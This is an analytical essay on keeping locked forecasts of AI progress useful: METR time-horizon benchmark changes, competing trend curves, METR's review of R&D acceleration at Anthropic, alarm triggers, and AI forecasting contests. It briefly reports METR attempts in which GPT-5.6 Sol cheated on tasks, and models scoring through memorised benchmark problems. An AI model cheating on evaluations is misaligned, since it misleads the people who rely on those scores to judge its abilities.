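Forecasters can follow a locked procedure exactly and still publish forecasts that are no longer useful. This can happen when the benchmark gets new tasks, when progress speeds up or slows down, or when scores keep rising while AI gets little better at real work. Such a change affects every later forecast, unlike a broken leg, which is an exceptional fact about one case. These changes are common enough that forecasters can write rules for them before locking the procedure.

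### When the benchmark gets new tasks

METR first measured time horizons with 170 tasks. Since January 2026 it has used 228. Costa found seven AI systems with horizons on both sets and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

If $\beta$ were 1, every horizon would change by the same factor, and a forecaster could convert all the old values with one multiplication. Costa estimates $\beta$ at 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so the ratio between two systems' horizons is larger on the new tasks. If one system's horizon was eight times another's on the old tasks, it is about $8^{1.206} \approx 12$ times as long on the new ones.

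The trend also gets steeper. For the same AI systems, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks becomes $7/1.206 \approx 5.8$ months on the new ones. A forecaster who combines old values for early systems with new values for later ones may therefore see an acceleration that comes partly from the change in tasks.

Dividing every doubling time by 1.206 would be an unreliable correction, because seven systems are too few to estimate that number precisely. The confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 6.9 months. Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems, but only 26 of the 62 systems in the audit have a METR horizon.

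The conversion also depends on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope is 0.976 on the log-odds scale, so the new scores look like the old ones shifted down by a roughly constant amount. The slope is 1.312 on plain percentages and 1.984 on logarithms. A rule to "link the two versions" is therefore incomplete without a scale. The document should specify the scale and the minimum number of systems tested on both versions, and require separate series if that minimum isn't met.

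Switching to another source is hard because METR's current task set supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's audit. The audit draws on 16 sources, but its results are about as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally. An error in METR's tasks could distort most of the public record, including many of the numbers a forecaster would use to check METR's results.

### Which value the procedure reads

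A published measurement can change even if the AI system doesn't. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first 50% time horizon for that model as 4 hours and 49 minutes. New tasks raised the estimate to 5 hours and 20 minutes in January 2026. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. At the pace METR has measured since 2023, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress, so most forecasts could still hold after the correction.

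The choice of success rate matters more. At 80% success, Opus 4.5's first horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Using the 50% value would have shown a big advance, but using the 80% value would have shown almost none.

In June METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, three 50% time horizons, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. A trend that starts at 12 hours in February and doubles every 131 days reaches 24 hours in June, so the three horizons are about half, three times and more than eleven times the trend value. The lowest and highest are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress on that trend.

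If the document only specifies "METR's published value", somebody has to choose among the three values after seeing them all. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure seems the best default for a forecast of useful work, because nobody can use work that the model only pretended to do. This will underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. The document should also set the date for reading the value, for example 60 days after METR first publishes one, and state that scoring ignores later corrections.

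A benchmark can also lose its value while its tasks stay the same. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who always wrote correct code might score only 84%.

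The 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues had forecast a score of 90% for the following month. A model might have needed luck or memorized answers as well as skill to reach that score. A stopping rule triggered only by the leaderboard's closure would not have caught this problem. The rule also has to specify whose judgment counts, since Epoch AI didn't rate the benchmark as flawed until September.

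### Two curves through the same points

Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress has sped up or is about to slow down, and both sides can cite a curve that fits the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures, including Epoch's index and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that its index has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

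In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so they concluded that growth had already begun to level off. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks. Ge and his co-authors measured error in raw time, the scale their S-curve was designed for, so the few longest horizons account for most of the error. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which give a tenfold miss the same weight at any length. The S-curve also has an extra adjustable parameter and was scored on the same data used to fit it. The researchers acknowledge these problems and present the curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

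New data soon went against the simple version. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. None of the 15 models had a horizon above 4 hours and 49 minutes, the record at the time, set by Opus 4.5, so the ceiling should be below ten hours. In February 2026, the month the paper came out, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had broken all METR's previous records. METR's revised estimate for it is about 12 hours. The newer tasks account for some of the difference, but they raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by only 11%.

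Ge and colleagues also offer a model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its ability to reason at length. When the first levels off, the second can keep the product rising, so a series of S-curves can look exponential for years. In their fit, growth from the underlying models was fastest in November 2024, and growth from reasoning would be fastest in June 2026. After that, growth would need another breakthrough.

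Past data can't easily settle this, because an S-curve begins as an exponential. Let $E$ be the exponential and $C$ the ceiling of an S-curve with the same early growth. The height of the S-curve is then

$$S = \frac{E}{1 + E/C}.$$

When $E$ is 10% of the ceiling, the two differ by only about 9%. Here is an example with a doubling time of four months and a ceiling of 64 hours.

| Months from the start | Exponential | S-curve |
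|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 12.8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 51 hours |

For the first 16 months, the gap between the curves is no bigger than METR's March correction. Even a twofold gap at 24 months would be hard to detect from one model's result, since the upper limit of METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so in this example its measurements would become unreliable just as the curves began to separate. Testing the curves on held-out data doesn't help much if that data comes from the period when they agree.

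A third reading is that AI capabilities jumped once. The forum page for *METR Time Horizons* includes an argument that the 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. Someone who fitted a single line across the jump would mistake it for a faster trend.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a recent change in pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had eleven weeks of access to internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

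Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report several estimates of how much faster scores have risen since October 2025. Their main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

| Data or method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
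| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

A locked procedure using public scores for the whole industry would therefore have shown a much smaller change than one using Anthropic's data. Infobae, citing METR's list of limitations, notes that Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow. If so, part of the 1.9 reflects a low starting rate rather than a fast current one.

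METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

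Experts had not clearly anticipated the change either. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An expert who adjusted a fixed trend forecast based on either view would have adjusted it too little.

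### When scores stop tracking useful work

By 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls. A procedure could have forecast the test score accurately and still misled anyone who wanted to know whether the models could do office work.

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that time horizons now have this problem. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds on tasks of different lengths inside their companies. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The corresponding horizons estimated from benchmarks are roughly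 six hours (41 times Google's figure) and nine hours (33 times OpenAI's).

Forecasters had expected some gap because METR measures how long its tasks take generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three to four times.

Naam, however, estimated the long benchmark horizons from capability index scores rather than from direct measurements, using a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by October was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 21 times Google's nine minutes. These ratios may be too low because Mythos is an older model, but they show how much the comparison depends on the rule of thumb.

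AI's horizon is shorter on company tasks than on benchmarks, but for a trend forecast, the size of that gap matters less than whether it is growing. If both horizons doubled at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's post-2023 pace, and a forecaster could add that delay to the forecast. Naam argues that this won't work because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends imply.

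The record covers only four months at one company, where employees choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over messier work as AI improves, the success rate at each task length can stay flat even as AI becomes more useful. Naam's adjustment tries to allow for ambiguous tasks, but people outside the company can't easily tell whether the mix of tasks has changed.

METR's evidence supports both sides to some extent. Its researchers warn that the acceleration at Anthropic may not extend to "messy" tasks, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also cites evidence that growth in Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

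Asking employees is a poor substitute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, since they came from informal polls and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure, the expenditure horizon, which concerns when AI agents become more expensive than people, but this measure also doesn't show how much AI speeds up researchers. METR thinks a controlled experiment, with the same researchers working with and without AI, would be extremely informative.

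### Rules to write before the lock

Forecasters can deal with Naam's problem in the document by separating the forecast from their claims about what it means. For example, they could predict METR's 80% horizon and also record the ratio of that horizon to OpenAI's internal one. If the ratio doubles, they keep and score the benchmark forecast but stop presenting it as a forecast of useful work. They don't have to change any number in the procedure.

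Some changes call for a fallback model, a second method that replaces the main one when it fails. The fallback has to use data that will still be available then. A forecaster who distrusts release dates might want to use training compute instead, but Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, and no compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026. An average of forecasts from several fitting windows is a safer fallback for a broken trend. For a retired benchmark, the fallback might be a composite index, provided the retired benchmark isn't a large part of it.

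Giving a locked procedure an end date limits the damage from changes that nobody noticed. The date should depend on the benchmark's reliable range as well as the calendar. A 50% time horizon that started at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 131 days would pass 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable, after 54 days. A one-year forecast of that horizon would therefore go beyond the reliable range before the end of spring. Switching to the 80% horizon leaves more room. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, a difference of about 3.4 doublings, or 15 months at that pace.

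When a forecaster revises the procedure, the new version should run alongside the old one until the old one's end date, each with its own timestamp and scores. If the old version is more accurate, readers can see that the revision made the forecasts worse. Without this overlap, a team could replace its procedure after every bad result and never have a poor record.

Many of these rules need a trigger, a condition under which the forecaster must act. A number alone isn't enough, as Anthropic found with its August risk report. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

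In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also become less confident in its measurements. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered improvements.

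If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true value exceeded 2 would be about 46%. Whether a trigger set at 2 goes off then depends mostly on rounding. A better trigger uses the probability. With the same standard error, a rule to act when the chance of exceeding 2 reaches 20% would take effect at an estimate of 1.75. The rule should also define the quantity being estimated, since "twice as fast as without AI" and "twice as fast as last year" are different comparisons.

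Experts can also state in advance what would change their own forecasts. The full title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* continues with a commitment to radically shorter timelines. Its definition of fourfold productivity is strict, because the AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Employees could report being 12 times as productive and still not meet that condition.

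### One trigger in numbers

Suppose a locked procedure forecasts METR's longest 80% horizon and reads the result every quarter. It assumes a doubling time of 131 days, which gives 0.7 doublings a quarter. Past errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, a figure invented for this example. The 90% interval is then

$$\pm 1.645 \times 0.5 \approx \pm 0.82 \text{ doublings},$$

or from the forecast divided by 1.77 to the forecast multiplied by 1.77. A sensitive trigger goes off when one reading falls outside this interval. A strict trigger waits for two readings in a row outside it on the same side.

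If the trend hasn't changed and the errors are independent, the sensitive trigger has a 10% chance of going off each quarter, so its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$. For the strict trigger, the yearly chance is about $3 \times 2 \times 0.05^2 = 1.5\%$.

Suppose progress speeds up immediately after the lock. If the new pace is 1.9 times the old one, which is METR's main estimate for Anthropic's index, the true trend moves ahead of the forecast by $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ doublings each quarter. If it is 1.4 times, the estimate for all developers, the trend moves ahead by 0.28 doublings each quarter. The normal distribution gives the chance that each reading falls above the interval.

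| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm within a year, if nothing changes | 34% | 1.5% |
| Alarm within six months, at 1.9 times the pace | 88% | 28% |
| Alarm within a year, at 1.9 times the pace | over 99% | 99% |
| Alarm within a year, at 1.4 times the pace | 92% | 43% |

The strict trigger almost eliminates false alarms and still catches a near-doubling of the pace within a year. But it will probably miss a 1.4-fold acceleration in that time.

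Real readings are less independent than these. Two models measured on the same flawed tasks can both score too high, so the strict trigger's false alarm rate would be above 1.5%. Requiring the two readings to come from different developers would help. The scoring rule also has to be fixed beforehand. Suppose the procedure forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for June, with an interval of about 14 to 42 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then count as a sign of slowing progress if scored at 11.3 hours and of acceleration if scored at 71.

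The document should specify what to publish once the trigger goes off. Suppose the latest horizon is 3.1 hours. Extrapolating the old trend six months ahead gives about 8 hours, and a trend 1.9 times as fast gives about 20. The fallback forecast could be the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 13 hours, with an interval from the bottom of the slower forecast's range to the top of the faster one's, roughly 5 to 34 hours. This interval is much wider than the original because the trend may have changed and the forecaster doesn't yet know its new speed.

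### What a false alarm costs

Claude Mythos Preview shows why one surprising model is hard to interpret. In the spring of 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* asked whether the model's jump on Anthropic's index was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch's index. A sensitive trigger could therefore have fired on Anthropic's index but not on Epoch's. METR's later findings suggest that the trigger would have been right about Anthropic, but METR's smaller estimate for all developers leaves more doubt about the industry.

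The choice between the sensitive and the strict trigger depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with late detection. In the example above, the sensitive trigger detects a 1.9-fold acceleration after about 5.3 months on average, and the strict one after about 8.8. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that such an acceleration begins, the sensitive trigger reduces the detection delay by an average of $0.2 \times 3.5 = 0.7$ months a year. It also adds an average of about $0.8 \times (0.34 - 0.015) = 0.26$ false alarms a year, counting only those in years without a change. The sensitive trigger is better if a false alarm does less harm than about $0.7/0.26 \approx 2.7$ months of forecasts from an outdated trend.

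The sensitive trigger is clearly worthwhile if an alarm only leads the team to publish a second forecast and spend a day checking the data. But if a company delays a product or a government changes a budget in response, a false alarm could easily do more harm than a few months of outdated forecasts. It could also make officials ignore the next alarm.

A team can use both triggers. After one reading outside the interval, it checks the data and adds the wider forecast beside the original. After a second such reading, from another developer, the wider forecast becomes official. If a safeguard takes months to build, detecting faster progress late is more dangerous than detecting a slowdown late, so the team could require only one reading above the interval but two below it. It should then expect more false alarms of acceleration than of slowing, and say so in the document.

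## AI systems that forecast without human intervention

Unlike a trend line, a language model can adjust a forecast in response to a news report without a rule written for that purpose. This makes it harder to distinguish a fixed procedure from expert judgement. A team can fix and timestamp the model, the prompt and the method of combining answers, and never change a forecast by hand, but the model still determines case by case, as an expert would, how far each piece of news should move the probability.

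Metaculus runs simple systems of this kind and publishes their prompt, which has stayed largely the same since 2024. In it, Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and gives it the question, the rules for resolving it, the date and a summary of the news. The model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and then gives a probability. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly.

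Unlike Grove and Meehl's formulas, a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, such as 60% on one run and 70% on another, because it usually generates words partly at random.

### From news to a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a more elaborate system, built by the company Cassi AI. The system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. Other systems combine forecasts with simple arithmetic. Nostreambot, the best-placed open-source entry in a Metaculus contest in spring 2026, takes the median of several models' forecasts. Its developer included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts are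 less correlated with those of the other models.

Combining several runs also reduces random variation, which was the main weakness of Dawes's experts. Let $R$ again be the share of the variance in single forecasts that isn't noise. For the average of $n$ runs, the share becomes

$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}.$$

If $R$ is 0.8, averaging five runs raises it to 0.95. Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, such as one caused by a news story that the search missed.

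Some systems end with a statistical recalibration, which corrects a habit of being too cautious or too confident. The developer fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to old forecasts with known outcomes, then converts each new forecast $p$ into $p'$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, while 50% stays where it is.

### What to freeze, and what still varies

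To lock such a system, a team has to fix the exact model version, the prompts, the search tools, the number of runs, the rule for combining them and the values of $a$ and $b$. Switching to a newer model changes the procedure and may not improve it. In the spring contest, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with Metaculus's prompt and the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 (higher is better). The 95% intervals overlap widely, so the upgrade may have made no difference.

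*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers rarely alter a model version after release but do change the hidden instructions in their chat products. A team should therefore call a dated version directly instead of using the chat product.

Web pages change, but the team can save every page the system retrieves so that others can check what each forecast relied on. The choice of search tool may have little effect on average scores. Eleven of the bots that Metaculus ran used the same model with different search set-ups, and noise could explain the differences in their scores. Bots with similar averages can still differ widely on single questions, and someone who has to publish one AI forecast needs to know about those differences. Running the system ten times on the same day would give a first estimate of how much its forecasts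 vary on a single question.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing test of these systems. Every two weeks, the organisers release new questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some come from four prediction platforms ("market questions"). The organisers generate the rest from five databases ("dataset questions"), asking, for example, whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Teams originally had 24 hours to answer 1,000 questions, too little time to answer them by hand.

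Superforecasters answered 200 of the questions in 2024 and clearly beat the best language model ($p < 0.001$). In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger wrote in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead by a modest gap.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters in accuracy. Its tests for a difference between each system and the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values mean only that the tests did not detect a difference, which a small sample can easily miss. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

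*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison. It objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although discussion and updating are central to their method. It also objects to the questions. For example, whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup counts as a market question, but it can be forecast largely from a sports database. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters had also warned that so many AI systems enter every two weeks that one may eventually pass the human score by luck.

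The most serious of these objections seems to be the age of the human forecasts. The AI systems answer different questions than the humans did in 2024, so the organisers have to adjust every score for difficulty. They accept that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and have planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects copying, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), used the benchmark's public data to calculate what a forecaster would score by submitting those prices unchanged. The figures are for August 2026, and higher scores are better.

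| Forecasts on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| The market price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Answering 50% every time would score 50, so the baseline models were almost useless without the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters also saw the price, so the objection about copying it applies to them as well as to the AI systems.

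The human score comes from 39 people and only 57 market questions with known outcomes. Cassi's Brier score is better by about 0.005, which is far too small a difference to establish whether Cassi or the human group forecasts better.

Nobody adjusts these systems' forecasts, but their best input on market questions is the market price, which summarises human judgement. A team that wants to forecast results on an obscure AI benchmark may find no market to supply a price.

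### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus compares AI systems with people who are forecasting at the same time, so the human forecasts are not out of date. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 AI systems forecast 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the systems could not see their answers. Metaculus combined the best systems into one team and the Pros into another. In the table, zero means the teams were equally accurate and a negative score means the Pros did better.

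| Contest | Shared questions | AI team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

Metaculus's Pros scored better than the AI team on 64% of the questions in the spring, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. Good Judgment had said that the Pros led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but that is no longer true.

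The best individual system scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten systems scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse than these because they included weak systems. Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual system. Forecasters who commit to one system in advance should therefore not expect it to be as accurate as the combined team of systems.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

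The Cup is weaker evidence of parity than the spring contest. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and a ranking doesn't show how large the lead was. Points went to the entrants whose forecasts were closest to the outcome for the longest time, which probably favours a system that can update at any hour. The Cup also covers only four months, so it can't show whether AI systems can forecast years ahead.

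### How answers leak into backtests

To avoid waiting months for each result, developers also run backtests, in which they try to withhold everything published after some past date from the system. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can still reach it.

In a backtest, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Consider a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, the answer must be no. Likewise, if a 2026 backtest includes the question "Will any system score 90% on this benchmark by 2028?", the answer must be yes, because only a yes could be known before the deadline. In one published question set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.

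Even a small share of questions that reveal their answers can distort a comparison. If a system would otherwise average a Brier score of 0.15, and one question in ten reveals its answer, the system's average falls to 0.135. That improvement is about three times Cassi's lead over the superforecasters.

Search engines also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to dates before October 2024. One page was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of correctly dated pages can also leak information, since today's search engine may rank an old article highly because of later events.

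Models may also have learned about events after their official training cutoff, and their training data can include other people's forecasts, which a model could repeat instead of making its own. On the site Manifold, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their bets.

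Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, give an idea of how much a complete leak can raise a model's score. They asked GPT-5.4 to date scientific advances made after its training cutoff, on a scale where 1 means the exact month. It scored 0.24 without search, 0.31 with search restricted to earlier material and 0.75 with the open web.

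Startups can also rerun a backtest on old questions, changing the prompt until the results improve. Backtests are still useful for finding bugs and discarding bad designs, but only a prospective test rules out leaked answers, because the answers don't exist when the system makes its forecast. The timestamps and registries that prove when a formula was locked work equally well for these systems.

### Forecasting AI progress in particular

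Most of the questions in these contests are not about AI. ForecastBench's five databases cover armed conflict, economics, share prices and Wikipedia, and only one of the 17 categories for the spring contest's 297 questions was AI. A system could therefore match the superforecasters overall and still be poor at predicting AI benchmark scores.

Wu and colleagues tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. For the yes-or-no questions, they asked whether a real result would happen by a given date, then changed a detail, for example by raising the required score, so that the right answer became no. The models were right 50% of the time across all AI topics, no better than guessing, and 64% of the time on questions about AI benchmarks.

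That result is encouraging but uncertain. There were only about 59 benchmark questions, so a single model's 64% would have a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 76%. Benchmarks also had the best result of many AI topics, and a result picked out that way is usually partly luck.

The models predicted the dates of AI advances much more accurately than the dates of advances in other fields. Their average score for AI was just under 0.5, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 elsewhere. A single forecast gets a score of just under 0.5 if it is off by about seven months. The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors across all fields ranging from four months to more than two years.

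The way Wu and colleagues chose the events exaggerates this lateness. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, which leaves out any that took longer than expected, so even an unbiased forecaster would look late on average. One prospective question avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, the researchers asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that score in May, and all six models had predicted a later date. This fits people's frequent underestimates of progress on AI benchmarks, but it is only one question.

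Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI advances. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. The comparison is little evidence about current systems, because GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023. People also answered after many of the events had happened, and although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised, a vague memory could still have helped. None of the six models in the main test combined search, repeated runs and recalibration as the best forecasting systems do, and those systems might do considerably better.

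ForecastBench, the Metaculus contests and this study all compare AI systems with people, but none compares a system's forecasts before and after a person corrects them. A team would need that comparison before allowing overrides. Companies already combine AI forecasts with human judgment. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work and says that language models have not matched its superforecasters in that work, though the sample is small. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British startup Mantic, treats the company's AI as another professional whose forecasts help him improve his own.

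If people and AI systems are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts may help, as averaging managers' and models' forecasts did in Blattberg and Hoch's study. The gain depends on how correlated their errors are. If both forecast a benchmark score without bias and with the same mean squared error, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error $(1+\rho)/2$ times that of either alone. With $\rho = 0.6$, averaging reduces the mean squared error by 20%. But if both start from the same market price or trend line, $\rho$ may be nearer 0.95, and the reduction is only 2.5%.

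## Recording adjustments and testing whether they help

To find out whether an expert's adjustments help, a team has to keep the fixed procedure's original forecast as well as the adjusted one. If it keeps only the adjusted forecast, nobody can tell later whether the procedure would have done better alone.

### Keeping both forecasts

The team first runs the locked procedure and stores its output with an outside timestamp. By a fixed deadline, the expert submits her own forecast, along with how far it differs from the procedure's, her reason for the change and her evidence. If she wouldn't change anything, she submits the procedure's number again. The team publishes both forecasts on the same day and scores both on every question, using a scoring rule it chose beforehand. It should state in advance which forecast is official, so that it can't later point to whichever did better.

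Asking people to give a reason for each adjustment can improve forecasts before anyone has scored them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) describes an experiment in which people made fewer harmful adjustments, but still made the helpful ones, when they had to request a change explicitly or explain it. People also adjust forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as pleasing colleagues or showing that they have done work, and few would record such reasons in a log they expect others to read.

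The log works best if experts choose from a short list of reasons, such as news missing from the data, a coming event, a fault in the data or general doubt about the model. The team can then score the adjustments made for each reason separately. It may find, for example, that adjusting for faulty data improves its forecasts but adjusting because of general doubt makes them worse.

The team also has to decide when the expert sees the procedure's number. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank. People who saw the model's number first gave forecasts that differed from it by about 8 percentile points on average, compared with about 19 for people who hadn't seen it.

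The expert should therefore forecast twice, once before seeing the procedure's output and once after. The first forecast matters most if the team plans to average the expert's forecast with the procedure's. Suppose the procedure gives 60% and the expert would have said 80%, but she moves to 70% after seeing the output. Averaging 60% and 70% gives 65%, so her original opinion gets a quarter of the weight instead of half.

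Business forecasters call the difference between the two scores forecast value added. If the procedure gives probability $p_i$ on question $i$, the adjusted forecast is $a_i$ and the outcome is $y_i$, the value added over $N$ questions is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_i-y_i)^2-(a_i-y_i)^2\right].$$

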